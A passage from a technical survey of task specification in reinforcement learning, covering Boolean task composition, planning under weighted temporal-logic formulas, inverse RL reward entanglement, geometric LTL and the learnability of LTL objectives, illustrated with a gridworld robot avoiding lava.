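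Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that the method can be simplified further. In a deterministic world, the best way to reach a goal is the same whatever else the task contains, so the values for each goal take only two forms, one for when the goal is wanted and one for when it isn't. The agent therefore needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every goal is wanted and one in which none is. To combine tasks, it applies set operations to their sets of goals and looks up the matching values.

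Their proof also shows how much depends on the world being deterministic. If an agent heading for one goal might slip into another, its best action depends on whether the other goal is acceptable too. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an environment where every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of learned values can cover them all. In practice the loss of return may be modest. In their test with 16 rooms, both methods of composition stayed close to the best possible return when the agent rarely slipped, but fell below it as the chance of slipping rose towards one half.

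The other limit is that a goal describes where an episode ends, not how the agent got there. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the algebra is designed for shortest-path problems. In the gridworld, a designer could encode the lava rule by ending the episode on any lava tile, but the drying rule would require the state to record whether the agent is wet. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later added such memory in a framework called Skill Machines. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe it as a finite machine in which each internal state runs one Boolean combination of skills until the agent reaches the required goal, and the machine then moves to the next state. It can carry out temporal-logic instructions such as delivering coffee to an office before picking up the mail.

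The two-valued rewards in this algebra are already close to specifications. Apart from the penalty for each step, each task is a yes-or-no condition on the last state of an episode.

### "And", "or" and "if" for specifications

Specifications combine through the same minimum and maximum, applied to the 0/1 values of whole traces. Besides "and", Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define "or" and "if":

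| φ_A | φ_B | A and B: min(φ_A, φ_B) | A or B: max(φ_A, φ_B) | If A then B: max(1 − φ_A, φ_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining the specifications doesn't require reconciling different scales, and their definitions stay the same with or without wind. In the lava example, the short route scores 0 and the safe route scores 1, regardless of the discount factor.

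Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the "if" column as task A triggering task B, but the formula doesn't specify the order of events. A robot that visits a brown tile first, then enters water and ends the episode wet, still satisfies "If the robot has been in water, it has been on a brown tile". To require a brown tile after water, the designer needs a temporal operator such as "since".

Combining automata is also mechanical. The designer runs them side by side and accepts a trace if they all accept it. The recharge rule and the lava rule need two internal states each and the drying rule needs three, which makes 12 combinations. Merging all the combinations that contain a failure leaves the five states of the complete machine described earlier. Without such merging, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten rules with three states each have 59,049.

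Logical composition combines only the descriptions of tasks. A robot that can satisfy φ_A and φ_B separately still has to work out how to satisfy both together, whereas the Boolean task algebra gives it the new policy immediately. Logical composition and methods like soft composition are therefore not directly comparable, because logic makes clear what the combined task is, while the other methods mainly save the work of solving it.

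### Does the agent have to do both?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues claim that an agent maximising the reward for "A and B" "must necessarily perform tasks A and B simultaneously". Later, when they combine a learned drying rule with the known recharge and lava rules, they mention the condition that there must be controllable traces that satisfy all of them.

Suppose the only charger on the board lies behind a wall of lava. No trace satisfies both "recharge" and "avoid lava", so every trace scores 0 and every policy is optimal, just as if the reward were zero everywhere. The robot could still avoid the lava, but the combined specification gives it no reason to. Rules that different people taught on different boards can conflict like this without anyone noticing until the rules are combined.

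When both tasks are possible but not certain, the agent maximises the probability of doing both. High success rates from two separate policies don't guarantee that any single policy can do both tasks. For example, one policy might recharge 95% of the time, always by crossing lava, while another avoids lava 95% of the time but never recharges. Each is good at its own task, but neither ever completes both.

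A single policy that achieves both rates does give a guarantee. It fails at each task at most 5% of the time, so it fails at one or the other at most 10% of the time, and completes both at least 90% of the time. In general:

Pr(A and B) ≥ Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1

The guarantee weakens as rules are added. If ten rules each hold 95% of the time, all ten are guaranteed to hold together at least half the time. With twenty such rules, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

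The robot also has no incentive to limit the damage once it can no longer satisfy the combined specification. If the wind blows it onto a lava tile, for example, it earns 0 whether it leaves the lava at once or crosses more of it, and it has no reason to dry off before recharging. The same happens if it has obeyed every rule but has too few steps left to reach a charger. A sum of rewards handles this better because each further lava tile still lowers the total.

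A conjunction also does not distinguish a serious failure from a harmless one. Suppose one plan completes the task 50% of the time and otherwise ends in lava, and another completes it 49% of the time and otherwise fails to recharge. The agent chooses the first plan, although most people would prefer the second.

### Priorities and minimum violation

One approach is to rank the rules. The robot first maximizes the probability of obeying the lava rule, and considers recharging only when choosing among the policies that achieve that maximum. This settles conflicts between the rules and keeps the lava rule in force after the robot has missed its chance to recharge.

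However, a strict ranking can stop the robot from ever recharging, as the penalty of 1,000 did. If every route to the charger carries a 1/32 chance of touching lava, the robot best satisfies the top rule by staying where it is. The designer can instead set a limit, such as requiring the robot to avoid lava at least 95% of the time and recharge as often as possible within that limit. The 95% is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which demonstrations of the separate rules do not supply.

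Another reply is minimum-violation planning, in which the agent breaks the rules as little as possible when it cannot obey them all. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, mention planners by Lacerda and colleagues that complete as much of a specification as possible when it cannot be fully satisfied. These planners work with formulas that a finite trace can confirm, such as "eventually reach a charger".

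"As little as possible" is hard to define. If one route to the charger crosses two lava tiles and another crosses five, both break the lava rule, so a planner that counts broken rules would rate them equally. It would have to count lava tiles to tell them apart. To choose between touching lava once and recharging while wet, it would also need to be told which is worse. The designer then has to assign weights again, though only for cases where the rules conflict.

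### Planning under several weighted formulas

Shah and colleagues study a related problem in which the learner is unsure what the task was. Inference from demonstrations may leave several formulas with different probabilities, and a planner that simply picks the most probable one ignores the rest. They define four ways to score a trace, in which satisfying a formula counts as +1 and failing it as −1:

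| Criterion | Score of a trace |
|---|---|
| Most likely | The result for the single most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | The sum over all formulas, counted equally |
| Minimum regret | The sum over all formulas, weighted by probability |
| Chance-constrained | As for minimum regret, but using only the most probable formulas, enough of them to reach a total probability of 1 − δ |

They recommend minimum regret for formulas that a learner inferred from demonstrations, and maximum coverage for formulas that come from several experts.

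The worked example is easy to adapt to the gridworld. With probability 0.7, the task is to reach a yellow tile and never touch lava. With probability 0.3, the robot must also visit a brown tile before the yellow one. Under minimum regret, a trace that goes to brown and then yellow scores 1.0. Going directly to yellow satisfies only the more probable formula and scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and touching lava scores −1. The robot therefore detours to brown, although the task probably doesn't require it.

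If the formulas conflict, the criteria can lead to different behaviour. In another of their examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a location that a third formula, with probability 0.8, requires. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the third.

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects, using formulas that a learner had inferred from 30 demonstrations. The learner had left 25 candidates, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable. In simulation, each attempt to place an object succeeded 80% of the time. The results for 20,000 simulated runs were:

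| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the automaton | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders of placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so a planner that used only that formula broke the rules in about half of its runs. On the physical robot, it broke them in 8 of 20 runs, while the other criteria led to no violations. Most of the benefit came from the first few formulas. Using three instead of one cut violations from 10,080 to 13, with an automaton less than twice as large. The more cautious criteria also produced less variety. Minimum regret used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders for placing the objects.

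A designer could use the same method to combine rules that are all known to apply, with weights for importance in place of probabilities. Suppose the recharge rule has weight 0.9 and the lava rule 0.1. The safe route from the first example satisfies both rules and scores 1, while the short route breaks the lava rule and scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The advantage over adding rewards on tiles is that any positive weight for the lava rule leads to the same choice, because the planner scores each rule once for the whole trace and does not penalize the longer route.

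This no longer holds if the planner discounts the final score. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Shah and colleagues used in their small examples, the short route is worth 0.69 and the safe one 0.66, so the robot crosses the lava. A designer who wants the weights to matter only when rules conflict should leave out the discount and set a deadline instead.

A rule's weight can represent either how confident the learner is that the rule applies or how bad it would be to break it, and a probability captures only the first. If the learner gives "never touch lava" a probability of 0.3 and a conflicting rule 0.7, a planner that minimizes regret using these weights will send the robot into the lava. When some mistakes are much worse than others, the planner needs a measure of severity as well as the probability.

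Shah and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind is equivalent to a reward machine. A designer who combines specifications and allows for conflict therefore ends up with a numerical reward again, but one that has memory and applies to whole traces.

### Composing learned behaviours at runtime

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that combines tasks in logic and reuses behaviour the robot has already learned. The robot learns how to act from demonstrations, but a person supplies the temporal-logic instruction after training, so the robot does not infer the specification.

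The method trains two neural networks on the same demonstrations. One is a policy that proposes short sequences of actions like those the demonstrators performed. The other predicts which atomic propositions, such as "the light is on", will be true the next time any of them changes. This prediction gives the robot some guidance before it has achieved anything. Checking only whether the light is on would not, because the result is the same whether the arm is moving towards the switch or away from it.

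When the robot receives an instruction, a program converts it into an automaton. Each internal state q gets a value γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of transitions from q to an accepting state, and states that can no longer lead to acceptance get 0. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes several action sequences (32 in the navigation test).
2. The second network predicts the outcome of each one.
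3. The controller calculates the expected value of the automaton state that each outcome would lead to.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest value, and the automaton updates its state from what actually happened.

In a simple navigation test, 10,000 demonstrations each showed a point moving to one of four coloured regions. The method then visited up to five regions in a prescribed order with a 100% success rate, although no demonstration included more than one. It also succeeded every time on three more complicated instructions, including one to keep visiting all four regions. The best of the competing methods tested on these instructions succeeded 18%, 12% and 60% of the time. Zoellner and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, and some of these need examples of complete instructions, which the training data did not contain.

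A harder test used CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. After training on six hours of recorded human play, the robot followed six combined instructions with an average success rate of 94.3%. A real arm, trained on 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring from it, alternated between a left and a right bowl for three full cycles in all five trials.

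Zoellner and colleagues also added safety rules that were not part of the training vocabulary, such as keeping the gripper open while closing a drawer. The robot completed the task and obeyed the extra rule in only 14% of runs on average, but this rose to 92.7% when they added a component that adjusts the chosen movement to increase its margin of safety. The component works only with rules that have a measurable margin, such as distance from a forbidden region or the angle of the hand.

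The controller plans only as far as the next change in the propositions, so it can choose a step that brings the automaton closer to acceptance but makes a later step physically impossible. Zoellner and colleagues say that they do not guarantee that the robot will satisfy every instruction. The values also have the same weakness as conjunctions, because after an irreparable failure every proposed action scores 0 and the automaton gives no basis for choosing among them. A designer using this method on a real robot would have to specify separately what the robot should do then, such as stop moving.

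## Will the environment change?

People usually want a robot to carry out a learned task in a new environment, such as a board with a different layout, stronger wind or fewer chargers. The Berkeley group argues that specifications still work after such changes but that rewards may not. The group's best-known evidence is a small demonstration in the 2017 paper.

### A learned reward that leads into lava

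Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from the gridworld, leaving only the task of recharging without touching lava. They applied maximum entropy IRL, which fits reward weights to reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, with as few other assumptions about the demonstrator as possible. The reward could depend on three facts: whether the robot was on a red tile, on a yellow tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a charger.

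Next they removed the top left charger and kept the reward and discount factor the same. On the new board, the path with the highest discounted total reward went through lava, although a safe path to another charger existed. They note that a different discount factor could prevent this, but someone would have to notice the problem and find the new value, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

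The two routes from the previous section show how this can happen. With a reward of 10 for the charger, a penalty of 4 for lava and a discount factor of 0.95, the short route through lava is worth 4.96. A safe route of n steps is worth 10 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Length of safe route | Value of safe route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 6.63 | Avoids the lava |
| 13 steps | 5.13 | Avoids the lava |
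| 14 steps | 4.88 | Crosses the lava |
| 20 steps | 3.58 | Crosses the lava |

If the loss of a charger lengthens the safe route from 8 steps to 14, the robot crosses the lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, it crosses once the safe route takes 6 steps.

The reward was already wrong before the board changed, because it ranked the lava route above every safe route of 14 steps or more. This mistake had no effect on behaviour because the 8-step route ranked highest. Under a specification, the lava route is never better than a safe route, however long the detour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore argue that an agent maximising their learned specification would still do the whole task on the changed board. However, a specification can also contain unnoticed mistakes if it lacks a rule that the demonstrations never tested.

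### Three senses of independence

A claim that a task description is "independent of the environment" could be about what the task means, what the agent should do, or what the learner concludes from the demonstrations.

The meaning of a formula does not change with the dynamics. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this. A specification written in terms of particular states and actions applies only to environments that have them. An "abstract" specification instead uses a fixed list of propositions, and each environment has its own labelling function, so "Never touch lava" applies to any board with labels for lava.

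Alur and colleagues define abstract reward machines in the same way, so this kind of portability comes from the labels rather than the yes-or-no form. Even the faulty reward, which adds 10 for yellow and subtracts 4 for red, applies to any coloured board and gives the same total for a given sequence of colours in any wind. But the weights do not determine which traces count as doing the task. The highest-scoring trace available might avoid lava on one board and cross it on another. This is what Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) mean when they write that moving a goal or slightly altering the transition probabilities can change the task a fixed reward encodes.

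Labels also have limits. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) studies how propositions relate to a robot's interactions with its surroundings, and gives conditions under which different ways of grounding them are sufficient to express a task. If a new robot's sensors cannot distinguish lava from a red carpet, the old formula still has a meaning, but the robot cannot determine whether it is satisfying the formula.

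The best policy and its probability of success depend on the dynamics, however the task is expressed. Suppose a robot follows a path of six tiles with lava just below them. If wind pushes it down with probability 1/32 at each step, it gets past safely about 83% of the time. If the probability is 1/4, that falls to about 18%. A detour that succeeds half the time is therefore the better choice only in the stronger wind, even though the specification is the same in both cases. The agent has to plan again whenever the dynamics change, which requires either a model of the new dynamics or experience of them.

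Inference also depends on the dynamics, because they affect how likely the demonstrations are under each candidate task. In the example where the robot slips into the water and goes to dry off, a learner that didn't know about slipping would treat the step into the water as deliberate. It might conclude that the task includes getting wet, and it would then apply that mistaken rule to every new board.

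### Reward shaping

IRL researchers have also studied why learned rewards fail in new environments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

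r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policy stays the same because, over a whole trace, the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trace that starts in s₀. (If episodes end, Φ should be zero in every state where they can end.) Designers use this to speed up learning, for example by giving the robot a small reward for each step towards a charger and a penalty for each step away. According to the theorem, these are also the only changes to a reward that are certain to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

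An IRL algorithm is given only behaviour, so in general it cannot distinguish the original reward from a shaped version. The difference can matter if the board changes, but not otherwise. Suppose Φ(s) is the highest total reward that an agent could earn starting from s on the old board. The shaped reward is then zero on average for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the learner stores these rewards for each state and action, a robot can earn the maximum possible total, zero, by repeating the demonstrator's old choice on every tile, whatever the new board is like. If "east" used to lead to the charger, "east" still earns the highest reward after someone moves the charger to the west.

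Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics. In several cases in their experiments, entangled rewards simply encouraged the agent to mimic the expert and failed to produce the desired behaviour when the environment changed.

### When a reward survives new dynamics

By contrast, a reward is "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about this, for agents that earn a bonus for randomness:

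- A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state.
- A learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it depends only on the state, the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward gives the right optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics there are "decomposable".

Decomposability means that a sum of two functions, one of the current state and one of the next, can be separated into its parts. It can fail on a board whose tiles alternate between dark and light, like a chessboard. Suppose every move takes the robot to a tile of the other colour. A bonus of 1 for each dark tile then does not affect behaviour, because every path collects it on every other step, so the learner cannot detect it. If a later version of the robot can stand still, it can collect the bonus at every step by waiting on a dark tile. Fu and colleagues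 note that an environment can be made decomposable by letting the agent stay put in each state, provided that it can get from any state to any other.

When all the conditions hold, the learner recovers the true reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length or never ends. But if an episode ends when the robot reaches the charger, a positive constant rewards the robot for arriving late.

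Their algorithm, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier relies on a learned function with two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the same form as shaping, so they can absorb it and leave the reward in g. For deterministic environments with a state-only true reward, Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the highest total reward obtainable from each state, each up to a constant. They report that the method recovered the true reward in small, randomly generated environments. In tests on changed environments, the rewards it learned still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. *f-IRL* (2020) proves the same kind of guarantee for a later algorithm,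 again by restricting the reward to states.

### A bad reward or a badly learned one?

According to *oIRL* (2020), rewards from IRL are "generally heavily entangled with the dynamics", and the lava failure looks like an example. Rewards attached to particular actions cannot explain that failure, because the reward in that demonstration depended only on features of the state.

A better explanation is that the demonstrations said too little about the size of the lava penalty. The theorem on state-only rewards assumes that the learned reward reproduces the optimal policy everywhere, including the probability of each mistake. A few demonstrations on one board do not come close to supplying this. In the route example, a demonstrator who takes a safe route of n steps instead of the 3-step route through lava reveals only that the penalty c is greater than 10(γ − γⁿ⁻²). With a discount factor of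 0.95, this gives:

| Safe route the demonstrator took | What it reveals about the penalty |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | More than 2.1 |
| 14 steps | More than 4.1 |
| 30 steps | More than 7.1 |
| 50 steps | More than 8.6 |

A penalty of 4 fits the 8-step demonstration. It might be correct if the demonstrator would cross a little lava to avoid a long detour.

Demonstrations on several boards would narrow the range of possible lava penalties, because a demonstration on a board with a long detour can rule out penalties that one with a short detour cannot. Fu and colleagues mention work by Amin and colleagues (2017) on using several training tasks to learn rewards that generalise to new tasks. For these two routes, a penalty of 9.5 or more makes the safe route preferable whatever its length, since the route through lava is then worth zero or less. A suitable reward therefore exists, but demonstrations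 on one board were not enough to find it. The specification needed less evidence because its form already rules out crossing lava to shorten the route. This is an advantage if the demonstrator would never cross lava, but the specification is wrong if they would sometimes make an exception.

### A case where no penalty works

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) there is a stronger argument against Markovian rewards, because it doesn't depend on how anyone learned them. An agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and has two possible actions:

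- Action 1 passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
- Action 2 leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever.

Action 1 never completes the task and action 2 completes it with probability 1 − p, so action 2 is better whenever p is less than 1. Now suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and the discount factor is 0.8. The total penalty, discounted from the moment the agent enters a bad state, is r for one step there and r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r for staying forever.

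| Slip probability | Average penalty, action 1 | Average penalty, action 2 | Penalty that makes action 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | r | 0.5r | Any r above 0.16 |
| 0.3 | r | 1.5r | None |

With a slip probability p of 0.3, increasing the penalty only makes action 2 look worse. The same is true whenever p is at least 1 − γ, which is 0.2 here. Littman and colleagues point out that a negative r would technically work, but it would reward the agent for bumping into things.

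A sum of rewards counts how many steps the agent spends in bad states, but the task depends only on whether it ever enters one. Littman and colleagues solve this with one bit of memory that records whether the agent has been in a bad state. Ending the episode without a reward at the first bad step also works, since action 1 then earns no reward and action 2 earns some reward on average for any p below 1. As with the drying rule, the reward lacked memory, which a reward machine could supply as well as a specification could.

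### Geometric LTL

Specifications pose a separate problem when the new environment's transition probabilities are unknown. The problem is worst for linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe infinite traces.

Littman and colleagues use an example like the following to show that even an extremely accurate model of the environment can lead to the worst possible choice. A robot must stay on a charging platform forever and can choose between two platforms. One is perfectly steady, so the robot will stay on it with probability 1. On the other, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling off at each step, so it will eventually fall, and its probability of success is 0. To choose correctly, the robot has to distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of one in a million, and no fixed number of trials is certain to be enough for that.

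Discounted rewards do not have this problem. The simulation lemma guarantees that the best policy in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment. Events far in the future have little weight, so very small risks have little effect on the total.

Littman and colleagues therefore proposed geometric LTL (GLTL), in which every temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. "Always on the platform" becomes "on the platform until the operator expires", and "eventually at a charger" becomes "at a charger before the operator expires". If an operator survives each step with probability 0.9, it lasts about 10 steps on average. The probability of satisfying the "always" formula is roughly 0.1/(0.1 + ε), where ε is the chance of falling off at each step. If ε is one in a thousand, this probability is about 0.99, whereas under standard LTL it would be 0.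 A small error in the model therefore changes the result only slightly.

A program converts a GLTL formula into a small decision process that tracks what has happened so far, and combines it with the environment. In one test on a 25-tile grid, the robot had to reach a red tile without touching blue and then go to a green tile. The combined process had 98 states. The robot walked around a wall of blue tiles to reach red. The rule against blue then no longer applied, so it took the direct route through the wall to green. On a similar grid, the robot kept its distance from dangerous tiles where it could, because each move had a small chance of going in the wrong direction.

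In the example with two actions, action 2 is better under the GLTL formula for "avoid bad states until you reach the goal", whatever the slip probability. (The paper has "action 1" at this point, which is a mistake.) Littman and colleagues call the specification environment-independent in this sense.

However, a limited lifetime brings back some of the effect of discounting. Suppose the operators survive each step with probability 0.95. A 3-step route that ends in lava 20% of the time succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95³ = 0.69. A safe route of 8 steps succeeds with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so the robot takes the risky route. If the safe route took 7 steps, the robot would choose it. In GLTL, the robot never prefers a route that is certain to touch lava to one that might succeed, but the length of a detour can still affect how much risk it takes.

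### What an agent can learn from samples

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies exactly which LTL formulas have this problem. It uses a standard definition of successful learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The agent knows the formula and can try actions, but does not know the transition probabilities. For any ε and δ, it must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

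Their theorem states that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is "finitary". A finitary formula has some fixed number of steps H after which its truth is settled, whatever happens later:

| Formula | When its truth is certain to be settled | Learnable in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| On a charger now and at the next step | After 2 steps | Yes |
| On a charger at some point in the first 20 steps | After 20 steps | Yes |
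| Eventually reach a charger | Possibly never, if the robot hasn't reached one | No |
| Never touch lava | Possibly never, if the robot hasn't touched any | No |

The negative half of the theorem also covers agents that can test any action in any state without travelling there first, and agents whose policies depend on the whole history.

The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In both, the agent waits in a starting state and has two actions. In one environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other, the actions are the other way round. The rest of the time, the agent stays where it is. The right action, repeated often enough, is certain to reach the goal, and the wrong one is certain to reach the dead end. Until the agent has seen itself leave the starting state, it can only guess which environment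 it is in. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least this many samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this gives 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples is always enough.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. With "never touch lava", walking on plain tiles forever satisfies the formula, but stepping on a single red tile after any number of plain ones violates it. They build the repeating pattern into the starting region of the two environments, and the same limit applies.

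They also tested several existing algorithms, varying p between 0.1 and 0.001 in the two environments above. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. This agrees with the theorem, although an algorithm may still work well in an environment where rare events don't matter.

### Why a fixed number of steps helps

A deadline avoids the problem because it limits how much very rare events can affect the probability of success. Suppose p is one in a million and the agent has 20 steps to reach the goal. Even the right action succeeds with a probability of only about 0.00002, so an agent that guesses wrong loses only that much, which is well within any reasonable ε. In general, an event with probability p at each step happens within H steps with probability at most H·p, so the agent can ignore events that are rare enough and learn about the rest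 from a limited number of samples.

To prove the positive half of the theorem, Yang and colleagues add the formula's memory to the state and reward the agent for satisfying the formula. This turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

The specifications in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) and in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia are on the learnable side of this boundary because their traces have a fixed length. Both papers give simplicity as the reason for fixing the length, and the 2017 paper lists tasks without a time limit as future work.

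Yang and colleagues list other options for designers who need a formula without a deadline. An algorithm can report the best ε it achieved, although this might be 1, which guarantees nothing. A designer can also use knowledge of the environment. If every possible event is at least as likely as the gridworld's 1/32 wind, the lower limit above is only 51 samples. The designer can also switch to a related language such as GLTL. Yang and colleagues conjecture that some of the relaxed versions of LTL are learnable, but do not prove it.

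These limits don't apply to an agent that already knows the dynamics and only has to plan. The average-reward objective, which scores an agent by its reward per step over an endless run, has a similar learning problem unless the designer makes assumptions about the environment. The difficulty therefore comes from the unlimited future rather than from logic itself.

### Turning a specification into a reward

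Many researchers convert a specification into a reward on the combined states described earlier, so that they can use existing learning algorithms. Alur and colleagues asked whether a policy that maximises such a reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, when the person writing the reward doesn't know the transition probabilities.

For discounted rewards, the answer can be no even with a formula as simple as "eventually reach a charger". Suppose a robot can jump to a charger, which works 90% of the time and otherwise breaks the robot. Or it can push at a stuck door in front of another charger, which opens with probability q at each attempt. The door is certain to open eventually, so pushing is the better choice. If reaching a charger is worth 1, jumping is worth 0.9γ and pushing is worth γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)). The discount factor needed to make the robot push depends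 on the door:

| Chance that the door opens per attempt | Robot pushes if the discount factor is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 |

A more elaborate reward doesn't solve the problem. Alur and colleagues describe a set of states and actions for which every discounted reward fails under some transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history. Their theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward and the discount factor without knowing those probabilities, and that the environment does not change.

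Several published methods change the environment, for example by adding the automaton's memory and a small chance of ending the run. Some come with a proof that the conversion is correct once a parameter such as the discount factor is close enough to 1. But how close depends on the unknown probabilities, as in the table, so in practice people choose a large value and hope it is enough.

Average rewards do better on simple formulas. A machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached a charger, and 0 before, has a long-run average equal to the probability of reaching one, whatever the transition probabilities. A similar machine works for "never touch lava". However, Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine with average rewards works in every environment for "keep returning to a charger forever". A robot that returns every thousand steps and one that returns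 every other step both fully satisfy this formula, but any machine that distinguishes returning from never returning ends up giving more reward for frequent visits. In some environments, it will therefore give a higher average reward for frequent visits with a risk of failure than for rare visits that are certain.

A conversion that preserves the best policy may still be of little use to a learning agent, which usually finds only a nearly optimal one. Alur and colleagues call a conversion "robust" if policies that are close enough to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the formula. They prove that "never do X" formulas have no robust conversion to discounted rewards if each step of the converted problem uses at most one step of the real environment. This is because, as in the platform example, small errors in the model have a small effect on discounted rewards but can completely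 reverse the best choice for such a formula. They also prove that no PAC algorithm exists for these formulas, even if the number of samples may grow faster than polynomially.

With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the 0/1 reward for whole traces is an exact conversion, whatever the transition probabilities are. However, the number of steps has to suit the environment. Twenty steps is more than enough on a board with a charger 8 steps away, but if the nearest charger on the next board is 25 steps away, every trace fails and someone has to choose a new limit.

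## Choosing the kind of specification and its vocabulary

A designer who decides on a specification still has to choose a language for it and a list of atomic propositions. Both choices limit the result, because the learner can only find tasks that the language and the propositions can express. The lava rule looks like this in the four main forms:

| Form | The lava rule | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
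| Temporal logic on finite traces | G ¬red | Short, readable and easy to combine |
| Deterministic automaton | Start in "safe". A red tile leads to "failed", which has no exit. Accept in "safe". | Expresses more tasks, and an agent can run it step by step |
| Signal temporal logic | G (distance to lava ≥ 2 metres) | Measures how well a trace keeps the rule |
| Constraint on a known reward | Lose 1 per step until reaching a charger, with red tiles forbidden | Keeps a preference for speed or low cost |

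### Formulas and automata

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine how some LTL formulas change meaning when traces end. On an endless trace, G F yellow ("always eventually yellow") means that the robot keeps returning to a yellow charger tile forever. On a finite trace, it only means that the last tile is yellow, because every earlier step then has a yellow tile ahead of it. A designer who copies formulas from work on infinite traces may therefore specify a different task from the one they intended.

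Automata can express strictly more than LTL on finite traces. For example, no LTL formula can require an even number of visits to a charger, but an automaton can do so with two states, switching between them at each visit. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of traces of even length. They also mention strict alternation between two conditions, but LTL can express this unless both conditions can hold at the same step. On a board where no tile is both blue and brown, a formula can require the robot to alternate between the two colors.

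According to De Giacomo and Vardi, people avoid automata and regular expressions because they seem procedural and low-level. Regular expressions also have no direct way to write "not" or "and". De Giacomo and Vardi propose a logic that allows regular expressions inside formulas and so has the full power of automata. The worst-case complexity of checking whether any trace can satisfy a formula is no higher in this logic than in LTL.

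The choice of language also affects which tasks count as simple for a learner. "Visit ten colours in any order" is a short formula with ten parts, but an automaton for it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which colours the robot has visited. The task therefore counts as very complicated if the learner favours small automata, but not if it favours short formulas.

A program usually converts a formula into an automaton before planning with it. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that formulas with only past operators are as expressive as those with only future operators, and that converting them to automata takes exponentially less computation in the worst case. But translating a future formula into a past one also takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write it in the past form from the start, as in the drying rule.

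### Signal temporal logic

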